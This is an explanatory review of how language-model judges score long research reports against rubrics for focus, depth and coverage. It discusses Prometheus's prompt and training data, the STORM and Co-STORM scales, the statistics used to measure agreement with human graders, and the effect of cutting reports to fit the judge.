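# Using scoring rubrics to have a language model judge long reports on focus and depth

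## Background: rubrics, judge models and measures of agreement

A scoring rubric is a written grading guide that lists the qualities to look for in a piece of work and describes what earns a high or low mark on each. Teachers have used rubrics to grade student essays for decades, and researchers now also give them to language models to grade text written by other language models. A language model used this way is called a judge model, or evaluator model. One of the harder tasks for a judge model is grading the output of deep research systems, which are AI systems that search for sources over many steps and then write a long report with citations.

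### Why long reports are hard to grade

Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, define a report as a text that tries to meet a stated need for information by finding relevant documents, setting out what they contain and citing them. Such a request has no single right answer, and two competent writers with the same documents will pick different facts and cover them at different lengths. Mayfield and colleagues describe an early sign of this in the summarization evaluations that the US standards agency NIST began in 2001. Harman and Over found that the model summaries people wrote for those evaluations differed markedly from author to author. The assessors also disagreed about how much of a model summary another text had covered.

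For years the usual automatic measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference text by a human writer. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested one version of it on open-ended questions from the forum Reddit. Repeating the question five times instead of answering it scored 20.0. The longest human answer scored 21.2 against the other human answers to the same question. The researchers' own system scored 24.4, but volunteers who saw its answer beside the human one chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. In interviews, the volunteers said that both texts were often fluent but one eventually went off topic. ROUGE hardly detects this, because a text can go off topic and still use the right vocabulary. It also measures depth poorly, because a sentence that names a cause may share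 the same key words with the reference as a paragraph that explains it.

Human readers do notice such things, but slowly. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each pair of answers, though each answer was only about a paragraph long. Most were computer science students, and they often knew too little about the topic to check what they were reading. Judging a report of several thousand words on a specialist question takes a specialist and much more time.

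### Judge models and rubrics

The judge model takes the specialist's place. Its prompt contains the original request, the report and usually a rubric, and it returns a score, often with reasons. In direct scoring, the model grades one report, say 4 out of 5 for depth. In pairwise comparison, it receives two reports and picks the better one. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, a paper about an evaluator model of that name, consider direct scoring harder, because the judge has no second text to compare with the first, but more practical, because nobody has to supply one. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since six reports make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A preference also doesn't show whether both reports are good or both are poor.

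Long texts cause problems for judge models as well as for people. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts the cases in which a judge gave no valid verdict, either because the text exceeded its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or because a safety policy led it to refuse.

A rubric for direct scoring names one quality to grade, called the criterion, and defines it in a sentence or two. It then gives a scale, commonly 1 to 5, and a level description for each score. For depth, level 2 might read "names the main issues but explains few of them", and level 4 "explains most issues with evidence but passes over the objections". Some prompts add a reference answer, an example text that would deserve a 5. Apart from the reference answer, these parts are familiar in school assessment. CLASS's *What is a rubric* (1997), a guide to assessment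 in education, lists the scale and the level descriptions as parts of a typical rubric and includes "focus" among its sample criteria for writing.

Scoring rubrics come from essay grading. Grouling (2022), in *What Is Old Is New Again*, traces them to the American education writer Joseph Mayer Rice, who in 1903 described sorting school compositions into five piles, from excellent to failure, and boasted of scoring 60 to 70 an hour. In 1912 Milo Hillegas published a scale made of sample texts, ranging from near-gibberish to Jane Austen, for teachers to compare with their pupils' work. The modern form came from a study at the Educational Testing Service, the American testing organization. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, with no instructions about what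 to value. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The researchers found five "schools of thought" among the readers, which gave different weight to ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. By 1974, according to Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, Diederich had turned these into a five-point rating slip with eight criteria, and two years of testing produced descriptions of high, middle and low work for each.

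Papers on judge models use "fine-grained" for two different kinds of rubric. Kim and colleagues use it for a five-level rubric, which covers one specific criterion and describes every score from 1 to 5. Benchmarks for deep research systems more often use it for a checklist rubric, which is a long list of small requirements, such as whether the report gives a certain figure or mentions a certain objection. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 expert-written requirements for a little over 100 research requests, or about 25 per request. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met or, in a second version, as fully, partially or not satisfied. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark of expert reports, also uses "granular rubrics" in the checklist sense. A finding that fine-grained rubrics help or harm a judge is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which kind the researchers tested.

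Judging a checklist item is often close to looking something up, and the total is a count, sometimes with heavier weights for the important items. A five-level score requires judging the report as a whole. A report could meet 24 of 25 checklist requirements and still ramble if none of them concerns rambling. Mayfield and colleagues advise treating a list of required facts as one assessor's opinion, since another competent person might list others. They also would not penalize a report for a properly cited sentence that matches nothing on the list.

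### Focus, depth and coverage

Focus is how closely a report keeps to its subject. Depth is how thoroughly it explores the topics it discusses, and coverage, or breadth, is how many of the subject's main aspects it addresses. Labels vary between papers. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) scores "Relevance and Focus" and "Coverage" but has no separate criterion for depth. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research reports, has experts rate breadth and depth separately.

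Suppose someone asks how well heat pumps work in old houses in cold climates. The report spends ten pages on efficiency at low temperatures, explaining why output falls, what field measurements have found, and why engineers dispute some of them. It stays on the question but leaves out insulation, noise and the cost of installation. A fair grader might give it 5 for focus, 5 for depth and 2 for coverage. If the writer cuts the ten pages to three and adds a paragraph on each missing aspect, coverage goes up and depth comes down. Adding a chapter on the history of refrigeration would make the report longer and lower only its focus. A single grade for "quality" would hide these differences, and a judge that rewards length would raise the report's grade for the added chapter when it should lower it.

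### What the agreement statistics measure

To find out whether a judge model can be trusted, researchers compare its scores with human scores on the same reports. They have many statistics for this, and the choice matters a good deal. Take six invented reports with these scores for depth:

| Report | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

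Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same measure to the scores' ranks. Here Pearson is 0.87 and Spearman is 0.90. Both are high even though only one score in six matches (report F) and the model's scores are on average a full point too high, 4.5 against 3.5. Neither correlation measures this offset, because adding a constant to every score from one rater leaves both unchanged.

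Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of exact matches for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In this example, given how often each rater uses each score, the raters would match a quarter of the time by chance. They actually match a sixth of the time, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Plain kappa counts a one-point disagreement as heavily as a three-point one. A common weighted version, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, gives 0.38.

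The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. In the example, the estimated variance is 0.50 between reports, 0.47 from one rater being more lenient than the other, and 0.20 residual. ICC(2,1) counts the leniency variance as error, so it is 0.50 divided by 1.17, or 0.43. Another version excludes the leniency variance, which gives 0.50 divided by 0.70, or 0.71. Papers sometimes report "the ICC" without naming the version, but they should name it because the choice can change the result this much.

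Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater has read only some of the reports. Alpha for the six reports is 0.27 when disagreement is measured by squared differences.

Pairwise agreement goes back to the order of the reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark of investment research, defines it as the proportion of report pairs on which human and model grading match. The six reports make 15 pairs. Human and model agree on 11 of them, counting the two pairs that both leave tied, and on the other four the model has a tie where the human has a preference. They never rank a pair in opposite directions. (The same phrase sometimes means agreement between two raters on single items, which is a different quantity.)

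Macro-F1 is used with checklist rubrics. For each verdict, such as "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. If the requirement is "depth of at least 4", the human passes three of the six reports and the model passes all six. F1 is then 0.67 for "met" and zero for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.33. *DRBench Pro* and *ResearchRubrics* both use this measure, and they merge "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" before computing two-way agreement.

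Which of these figures matters most depends on how the scores will be used. This judge is adequate for someone who only wants to know which of the six reports are deeper, but not for someone who publishes every report that scores 4 or more. If the judge's error is steady, a simple adjustment can reduce it. Subtracting a point from each of the judge's scores leaves Pearson at 0.87 but brings four of the six into exact agreement and raises ICC(2,1) to 0.75. This adjustment requires human scores to reveal the error.

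### Reports, systems and the human yardstick

So far the comparison has been at report level, which means checking whether two raters give the same individual reports similar scores. Benchmarks often need something easier, a ranking of the systems that wrote the reports. System-level agreement is agreement between two raters on that ranking, after averaging scores over many reports. If one system wrote reports A, B and C and another wrote D, E and F, the human's average scores for the two systems are 2.7 and 4.3, and the model's are 4 and 5. Both rank the second system higher, so system-level agreement is perfect. However, the model gave the same score to every report from the same system, so it missed all the differences the human saw within each system.

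System-level figures tend to look better because averaging cancels random error, but they also rest on very few points. With three systems, a judge guessing at random would get the whole order right one time in six. Averaging also doesn't always separate systems with similar scores. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judge models grade three deep research systems on 65 questions with a checklist rubric. The gap between the top two, from Google and OpenAI, was statistically significant under Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) but not under Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). *DRBench Pro* measures agreement closer to the level of individual reports. It correlates the scores of the six reports on each task and then averages the correlations over 12 tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't inflate the result.

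Any agreement statistic needs a baseline, and the natural one is how well humans agree with one another. Their agreement is often low. In the 1961 study, the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. The Wikipedia editors who rated articles for Shao and colleagues used defined criteria, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.26 for relevance and 0.35 for coverage.

Disagreement of this kind limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with those of human readers. If each reader's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, and two readers correlate at 0.31, then a judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31) with a single reader, and about 0.76 with the average of three such readers. A correlation of 0.5 might therefore be poor or close to the maximum possible, depending on how much the readers agree.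 A study that averages several experts, as *DRBench Pro* does with three, will tend to report higher correlations than one that uses a single rater.

The same arithmetic makes a popular result somewhat less impressive: a judge model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts with three judge models on 4,052 checklist items and found an average kappa of 0.69 between model and human, against 0.62 between humans. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge model that compared pairs of research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time; chance would give 50%. The second study had only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%. Even if the estimates were more precise, a judge could agree with experts more than they agree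 with each other just because it is less noisy than one person. It would then be a good guide to experts' average opinion of a report, including any mistake that most of them share.

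## How the evaluator model is prompted and trained to score

Several prompts now used to grade long reports are based on one that Kim and colleagues wrote in 2023 for Prometheus, their evaluator model. Later researchers have kept its layout and its requirement that written reasons come before the numerical score. Prometheus itself is less suited to long reports because Kim and colleagues built it for answers of a few paragraphs. People who wanted to grade reports with it had to cut them to fit.

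### The parts of the prompt

The prompt is a template that opens with instructions to write detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, "not evaluating in general", and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. It then has slots for the instruction the writer received, the response to grade, a reference answer that would score 5, and the rubric, which has one criterion and a description of each of its five score levels. The template ends with the heading for the feedback, and the model continues from there.

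Kim and colleagues explain that without a rubric and a reference answer, a judge would have to work out which qualities matter for the instruction, then roughly what a good answer contains, before it could compare the response. With a rubric the judge can skip the first step, and with a reference answer it can skip the second. The reference answer also lets the judge grade solutions to problems it can't solve itself, which it probably couldn't do otherwise.

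The model writes its feedback before its score because a language model bases each new word on the words already there, so the score can depend on the reasons. If the score came first, the reasons might only justify a number already given. Kim and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A human reader can also check the feedback. The model prints a fixed marker between the feedback and the score so that a program can find the number. In 2023, Llama 2, the open model from Meta that Kim and colleagues started from, often gave its score in a form that programs could not reliably extract.

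To see what each part contributes, the researchers trained versions of the smaller Prometheus model (7 billion parameters, or 7B), each with one part missing. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each version's scores and those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

| Version | Test with rubrics seen in training | Test with new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
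| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

For the tests in the first two columns, the reference answer matters far more than the rubric. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 general questions, removing either one lowers the figure by about 0.10. The difference is probably because GPT-4 wrote the responses in the first two tests with the reference answer in its prompt, which makes comparing the two texts unusually informative. The Vicuna Bench responses came from other models that never received the reference answer, which is closer to the situation of someone grading reports.

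### How Prometheus learned to score

GPT-4 was the usual judge at the time, but Kim and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't inspect it, OpenAI could change it without notice, and it was expensive. They estimated that grading 16 models on 1,000 items each could cost over $2,000. They wanted a small open model that could do the same work, and they used GPT-4 to make its training data.

The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, then expanded the set to 1,000 by showing GPT-4 four at a time, asking for a new one, and having it paraphrase the results. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions with reference answers, for a total of 20,000. For each instruction, it wrote five responses with feedback, one for each score from 1 to 5, for a total of 100,000. The equal numbers kept Prometheus from learning to favor one score. Each response also had to have as many sentences as the reference answer,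 so that Prometheus wouldn't learn to treat length as quality. Most responses were about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

GPT-4 wrote each of these responses to match a score it had been given, such as 2, along with feedback to justify that score. The training data treats this target score as the correct answer. GPT-4 did not grade the finished responses, and no person checked each score by grading the text. GPT-4 didn't hit its targets very precisely. When it graded a test set made in the same way, its scores correlated at only 0.74 with the target scores. The larger Prometheus, with 13B parameters, reached 0.86, which is less surprising than it sounds, since it had trained on 100,000 examples of what GPT-4 writes when given a target score.

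In the paper's best-known result, nine crowd workers scored 45 short answers, each under a different rubric. The 13B Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model. With only 45 answers, the 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus and GPT-4 are statistically indistinguishable.

These 45 answers may also have been easy to grade. On the full Vicuna Bench and on MT Bench, another set of 80 questions, Prometheus correlated with GPT-4 at only 0.466 and 0.473, while GPT-4 correlated with its own repeated scores at 0.925 and 0.952. On the 45 answers, Prometheus and GPT-4 correlated with the human scores at 0.897 and 0.882, which is possible only if they correlated with each other at 0.58 or higher. The human sample was therefore probably not typical of the two benchmarks. It left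 out mathematics and coding questions, and part of it came from the test set that GPT-4 had written to order, with equal numbers of responses intended to earn each score from 1 to 5. A high correlation is easier to get when quality varies that much, and reports from competing systems usually vary less.

The crowd workers also compared the written feedback, and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They tended to reject GPT-4's feedback as too general and Prometheus's as too critical. Their preference doesn't establish that the feedback was correct. In one printed example, a puzzle, a man stands facing a pole just after sunrise and the pole's shadow falls to his right, so he must be facing south. Prometheus's feedback incorrectly gave the direction as west, while GPT-4's gave the right direction but the workers found it too abstract.

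The first Prometheus learned only direct scoring. To make it choose between two answers, the researchers had it score both, repeating until the scores differed. On 221 pairs of answers, it agreed with human preferences 79% of the time, against 89% for GPT-4. *Prometheus 2* (2024) added training in pairwise comparison. Its developers trained a separate model for each task and merged them by combining their parameters. The merged models beat the other open evaluators on four benchmarks of pairwise comparison. The largest did so even on test sets that resembled the other evaluators' training data. On unfamiliar test sets, the new models at least halved the gap between open evaluators and proprietary models. These gains were in pairwise comparison, but the people who used Prometheus 2 on reports used it for direct scoring.

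### Cutting reports to fit

STORM, the article-writing system that Shao and colleagues built, could write up to 4,000 tokens in their experiment, or about 3,000 words. Prometheus could handle only 4,096 tokens, including the prompt, the rubric and its own feedback. So Shao and colleagues left out the reference answer and trimmed each article to 2,000 words by repeatedly removing text from its shortest section.

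Shao and colleagues defend removing the reference answer by noting that Prometheus had also agreed well with human preferences without one. That result applies to choosing between two short answers, but they used direct scoring, where the version of Prometheus without a reference answer had done clearly worse. Their decision was reasonable given the limit, but the validation figures for the complete prompt don't apply to the shortened prompt.

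The second cut changes what the judge is grading. Suppose a 3,000-word article has six sections, of 900, 800, 500, 350, 250 and 200 words. The trimming deletes the last three sections and takes 200 words from the third. The judge then scores coverage on a text that is missing half the topics the writer included. It scores depth only on the longest sections, which are probably the most thorough. The focus score can improve, because a digression in a short section is deleted before the judge sees it. A system that writes many short sections also loses more topics than one that writes a few long ones, so the trimming may affect how systems compare.

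It is hard to tell how much the trimming mattered for STORM. Its articles averaged 4.88 out of 5 for coverage, so the trimming can't have lowered their average by more than 0.12. But the average may be this high partly because the judge hasn't detected missing topics.

Later article-writing systems in this line of research switched to the 7B version of Prometheus 2 and kept the 2,000-word limit. The limit removes a third of a 3,000-word article but four fifths of a 10,000-word report, and a depth or coverage score based on the remaining fifth is a very poor measure of the whole report.

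### Listing errors before the score

*AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a report-writing system of the same name, includes two prompts that change what the judge writes before its score. The prompt for outlines repeats the Prometheus task description almost word for word, including the reference answer. However, it has the judge list the response's major and minor errors instead of giving general feedback, still based strictly on the rubric.

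When scoring the report's text, the evaluator is also prompted to identify errors. The prompt includes the topic, the text, one criterion and descriptions of five score levels, but no reference answer. A major error severely affects the task and may change the meaning of the output. Minor errors are smaller imperfections, including points that are purely the evaluator's subjective opinion. The evaluator may report no errors, and it gives the score last.

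General feedback can be vague, as the crowd workers found with GPT-4, but each item in a list of errors has to refer to something specific. Listing errors works well for focus because the judge can point to a digression in the text. It works less well for depth because a shallow report usually lacks an explanation, and the judge can only list that omission if it can identify what should have been there. A reference answer might help with that. The definition of a major error doesn't fit depth very well either, since every sentence in a report can be accurate without the report explaining anything.

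The prompt also doesn't specify how many points to deduct for each error, so two judges might list the same three minor errors and give a 4 and a 3. And a judge told to find faults may find them in a good report, which was already the crowd workers' main complaint about Prometheus. The experiments in *AgentCPM-Report* compare training stages, ways of writing and stopping rules, but not judge prompts, so the benefit of listing errors is plausible but not tested there.

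### Whole reports, single sections and separate calls

Another way to deal with length is to grade a report in pieces, which avoids cutting any text and shows which parts are shallow. But a rubric written for a whole report may not make sense for a piece of one. *AgentCPM-Report* applies its text prompt to individual passages of 100 to 2,000 tokens, although the prompt refers to an entire academic survey. To earn a 5 for coverage, a text must deal thoroughly with every crucial aspect of the topic. Hardly any single passage could do that, and trying to would probably result in a bad passage.

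*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj et al., 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. The evaluation covers both individual sections and the whole report, and measures redundancy and trustworthiness as well as quality. Evaluating both is useful. In the earlier example of a report on heat pumps, a judge that received only the chapter on the history of refrigeration could give it a 5 for focus if it kept to its own heading. To notice that the chapter doesn't belong in the report, the judge needs at least the original question, and preferably the rest of the report.

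Coverage is even harder to judge from section scores, because every section can be complete while the report lacks another section that the subject needs. A judge also can't detect repetition unless it sees both passages. Jia and colleagues mention an existing benchmark, ReportEval, whose judges look for repetition in pairs of paragraphs. That takes many comparisons, since AgentCPM-Report's finished reports average about 40 headed sections and subsections, and comparing just those, rather than paragraphs, would involve 780 pairs. Grading in pieces probably affects depth the least of these qualities, though a judge could still mark a section down for leaving out an explanation that appears two pages later.

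Nomad also combines direct scoring with comparison, but for research ideas rather than reports. Before Nomad investigates anything, a language model scores each candidate hypothesis for relevance on its own, then scores all the hypotheses in the batch relative to one another. In one printed batch of five, the relevance scores range from 1 to 10, which avoids the crowding near the top seen in STORM's coverage scores. However, a 10 means only that a hypothesis was the best of its five, so it can't be compared with a 10 from another batch. For reports, such a method could help rank several answers to the same question, with the same limit as pairwise comparison.

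A prompt can also ask for a score on one criterion or on several at once. The Prometheus prompt has room for one, so a report graded on four criteria goes through the judge four times. Shao and colleagues graded articles on 100 topics from five versions of their systems on four criteria, which takes 2,000 calls at one criterion per call. Asking for all four scores in one prompt would take 500. With long reports the saving is considerable, since most of the cost of a call comes from reading the report.

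When a single call scores every criterion, the scores may not be independent. The model can see its verdict on depth while it writes its verdict on coverage, so harsh comments on depth may lower the coverage score. Separate calls prevent this, but they can still count the same flaw twice. A report that ignores installation costs can lose a point for coverage in one call and a point for depth in the next. Prometheus was trained only on prompts with one criterion, so a combined prompt would have been risky. General models don't have this restriction, but anyone who switches from separate calls to a single one should first grade a sample of reports both ways, because the new prompt itself might change the scores.

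### General models as judges

The judges in *AgentCPM-Report* are all general-purpose models. The project involved five of them, two for rewards during training and three on outside benchmarks.

| Judge model | What it judged | Form of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Outlines and passages, during training | 1 to 5 on each criterion, after a list of errors |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole reports, during training | Comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability |
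| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reports on DeepResearch Bench | The same four qualities |
| o3-mini | Reports on DeepConsult | Comparison with a report from OpenAI's deep research system |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reports on DeepResearchGym | Clarity, depth, balance, breadth, support and insightfulness |

*Autorubric* also used general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, as its two judges. Two papers are too few to represent the field, but the reasons for the change to general models are fairly clear. A general model with a large context window can read the whole report, and it follows instructions about the score's format without special training.

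The old objections to general models have also weakened. Alibaba's two Qwen models have public weights, so anyone can run the same version again. The paper gives dated versions for two of the proprietary judges, o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), so other researchers can request the same models for as long as the company offers them.

A trained evaluator might still do better if it were trained on reports. Kim and colleagues found that the match between training and test data had a strong effect. They trained a version of Llama 2 on data from FLASK, a benchmark with 12 broad rubrics. It agreed with GPT-4 more than Prometheus did on FLASK (0.517 against 0.467), but far less on new rubrics from Prometheus's own test set (0.454 against 0.860). By that reasoning, an evaluator for reports needs thousands of reports with trustworthy scores, which are expensive to collect. GPT-4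 could write a 150-word answer that deserved a score of 2, but it is much harder to generate a 5,000-word report whose only flaw is a specific weakness in depth.

A general model doesn't by itself give useful scores. On DeepResearchGym, AgentCPM-Report's reports on 100 questions averaged 100.0 each for depth, breadth and insightfulness, so practically every report got full marks and a deeper one couldn't have scored higher. On DeepResearch Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same system got 52.64 for insight and 50.54 for comprehensiveness, which leaves plenty of room for better reports to score higher. The judge, prompt and questions all differ between the two benchmarks, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

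## How rubrics for focus and depth are written

A judge can only separate good reports from better ones if the rubric describes a difference that the judge can find in the text. Such differences are hard to describe for focus and depth. Two related rubrics, from the Stanford systems STORM and Co-STORM, illustrate the difficulties, and later researchers have reused their wording.

### The STORM and Co-STORM scales

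Shao and colleagues took their criteria for STORM from Wikipedia's standard for a "good article". They worked with two experienced Wikipedia editors to write five-level rubrics for interest, organization, focus and coverage. They measured the fifth criterion, verifiability, by having a small language model check whether the cited passages supported each sentence, rather than by giving the judge a rubric.

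The ten editors who later rated articles by hand used a seven-level version with the same wording plus two more levels, 2 and 6. The judge's scores from 1 to 5 therefore match the editors' levels 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Shao and colleagues count an editor's 4 as good quality, but the same description earns only a 3 from the judge. Multiplying the judge's average score by seven fifths doesn't convert it to the editors' scale, because going from 3 to 4 on the judge's scale is one step on the editors' scale, while going from 4 to 5 is two.

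The judge's scale leaves out level 2, which for focus means "mostly off-topic with some relevant points", so a report like that has no obvious place on the scale. The lack of a level 6 matters less. For coverage, level 6 requires thorough treatment of all "significant" aspects and level 7 requires thorough detail on all "crucial" ones, and few graders could tell these requirements apart.

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes Co-STORM, a later system from the group behind STORM that is meant to help people find things they wouldn't have known to ask about. The user watches several AI agents discuss a topic, can join in, and gets a report at the end. The paper keeps STORM's coverage scale word for word, rewrites the focus scale, and adds scales for depth and novelty. *AgentCPM-Report* reprints these four scales and uses them for rewards in training. The table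 gives shortened versions of the levels for focus, coverage and depth.

| Score | Focus, STORM | Focus, Co-STORM | Coverage, both | Depth, Co-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off topic | Strays far from the topic, with many irrelevant detours | Little or nothing on the main aspects | A basic overview with significant gaps |
| 2 | Somewhat on topic, with several digressions | Some relevant information, but many sections stray | Some main aspects, but not others | Some detail, but many important aspects unexplored |
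| 3 | Generally on topic, with a few unrelated details | Mostly on topic, with occasional digressions that are still useful | Most main aspects, but may include unnecessary details or miss relevant points | Key aspects, but some areas may lack detail |
| 4 | Mostly on topic, with infrequent digressions | On topic throughout, with minor divergences that add value | All major points, with very little extraneous information | Most aspects in detail, with minor gaps |
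| 5 | Entirely on topic, and every piece of information contributes | Consistently on topic, even when exploring divergent but highly pertinent aspects | All crucial aspects in thorough detail, with nothing irrelevant | All relevant aspects in comprehensive detail |

### One digression under two focus scales

One of STORM's articles was about the 2022 AFL Grand Final, the championship match of Australian rules football. A Wikipedia editor complained that it had "a lengthy digression about KISS", the rock band. The editor thought the passage unnecessary because the article could link to Wikipedia's page on the band.

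Suppose the rest of the article stays on the match. It can't get a 5 on STORM's focus scale, because the passage on KISS doesn't help the reader understand the match. A 4 seems right, since one digression is "infrequent". But the scale covers how often digressions occur and ignores their length, so five paragraphs on KISS would lower the score no more than one would. A grader who thinks length should matter might prefer a 3, although the description of that level mentions only "a few unrelated details", which sounds like a smaller fault than a digression.

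On Co-STORM's scale, the score depends on whether the passage is useful. A reader who was glad to learn about the band could give the article a 4, or even a 5 if the band seemed highly pertinent. The editor, who saw no use in the passage, would have trouble finding a level that fits, because none covers a single useless digression in an otherwise focused report. Levels 3 and 4 both require digressions to have some value, and level 2 is for reports in which many sections stray. A judge would probably choose 3 in this case and ignore half of its description.

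Each scale suits the system it came from. STORM writes encyclopedia articles, and an encyclopedia has a separate article on KISS, so the material belongs there. Co-STORM is for people who are exploring, and its novelty scale rewards material that relates to the user's intent without following directly from it. A report that "strictly follows the user's initial intent" gets a 1 for novelty. On STORM's strict focus scale, a Co-STORM report would have lost points for the same passages that earned it points for novelty.

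One of Co-STORM's results fits this reading. The system includes a moderator, an agent that moves the conversation in new directions by asking about sources the others haven't used. When Jiang and colleagues removed the moderator, the average focus score fell from 3.78 to 3.56. If the scale penalized every departure from the topic, the score might have risen instead. But depth also fell, from 3.77 to 3.41, so the reports may just have been worse.

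Anyone who borrows a focus scale should check what its first users wanted it to measure. *AgentCPM-Report* applies Co-STORM's lenient scale to a system that answers a fixed question, and it keeps the original criterion of how well the report maintains focus "given the dynamic nature of the discourse". In Co-STORM, the discourse was the conversation between the user and the agents. AgentCPM-Report has no such conversation, so a judge can only ignore the phrase or treat it as a reason to excuse digressions.

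### Where the criteria run together

STORM has no criterion for depth, but its coverage question asks whether the article offers "an in-depth exploration of the topic" as well as good coverage. The level descriptions for coverage deal mostly with how many aspects the article includes. Only level 5 requires thorough detail, so an article with one sentence on each major point could get a 4. The word "depth" appears in only one level description, under interest, where an article with a basic narrative "lacking depth" gets a 2.

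The editors noticed depth, but the rating form had no separate place to record it. One wrote that the AI articles "had more depth" than the Wikipedia articles. Another complained that the article on LK-99, a material once said to be a room-temperature superconductor, gave too little information about a study that had simulated it. In a comment on an earthquake article, an editor asked for more about long-term recovery. Shao and colleagues list both complaints under missing important information, although the first concerns depth and the second is closer to coverage.

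STORM's coverage scale also includes focus. At level 3, an article may "stray into minor unnecessary details or overlook some relevant points". These are opposite faults, so a writer who gets a 3 can't tell whether to cut or add. Levels 4 and 5 limit irrelevant information too, so the article can lose a point for focus and another for coverage because of the passage on KISS. In the earlier heat pump example, the added chapter on refrigeration would lower the focus score and rule out a 5 for coverage.

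Co-STORM's depth scale has the more serious problem of measuring depth largely by how many aspects the report explores, which is close to coverage. The first version of the heat pump report, which dealt only with efficiency at low temperatures, deserved a 5 for depth and a 2 for coverage. On Co-STORM's scale it gets a 2 for depth too, because it leaves "many important aspects unexplored". A report on one narrow part of its subject can't score well on this scale, however thorough it is.

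If the rubrics for depth and breadth overlap in wording, their scores will tend to rise and fall together. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, three systems ranked in the same order on both criteria. Co-STORM averaged 3.79 for breadth and 3.77 for depth, STORM with follow-up questions averaged 3.61 and 3.43, and a chatbot with web search averaged 3.50 and 3.26. Overlapping wording could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because some systems are better at both.

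*PROXYQA* (Tan and Guo, 2024), a benchmark of long answers, combines coverage and depth in a single scale called "knowledge coverage", scored from 0 to 5. A report gets a 2 if it offers some useful information but "lacks depth and detail", and a 4 if it is comprehensive with appropriate depth and detail. A complete but shallow report and a detailed but incomplete one could easily get the same score. This is defensible for picking the better of two reports, which is how Tan and Guo used the scale, but it is much less useful for deciding what to improve. DEER avoids the problem by separating coverage items from quality items.

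### Levels that differ by an adjective

A quick way to test a scale is to remove the words of praise and blame and check whether the remaining text still separates the levels. Co-STORM's depth scale uses "superficial", "moderate", "good" and "excellent". Without them, level 3 describes a report that covers the key aspects but may lack detail in some areas, and level 4 describes one that explores most aspects in detail with minor gaps. A report that explains eight of ten aspects well fits both descriptions, so the judge has to decide whether the other two count as "some areas" or "minor gaps".

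Adjacent levels of STORM's focus scale are hard to tell apart. An article at level 3 is "generally on topic" and one at level 4 is "mostly on topic", which many people would treat as synonyms. The level 3 article also has a few unrelated details and the level 4 article has infrequent digressions, but neither is clearly better. Co-STORM's novelty scale is similarly unclear, giving a 4 for "several" new aspects and a 5 for "numerous" ones.

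Words like "many" and "most" can mark a real difference between levels if the judge knows what to count. "Many sections diverge", at level 2 of Co-STORM's focus scale, is fairly clear because a report has a definite number of sections. "Most aspects" is less clear because the rubric doesn't list the aspects, so each judge has to make its own list. A rubric written for one question can name the aspects, which is an advantage of the criteria that DeepResearch Bench generates for each task.

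The 20 volunteers who tried Co-STORM had even less guidance. They rated relevance, breadth, depth and serendipity as "terrible", "poor", "average", "good" or "excellent", and the form explained depth only as "improving the depth of exploration". They were judging their experience of looking for information rather than the report, so their answers don't test the wording of the report rubric.

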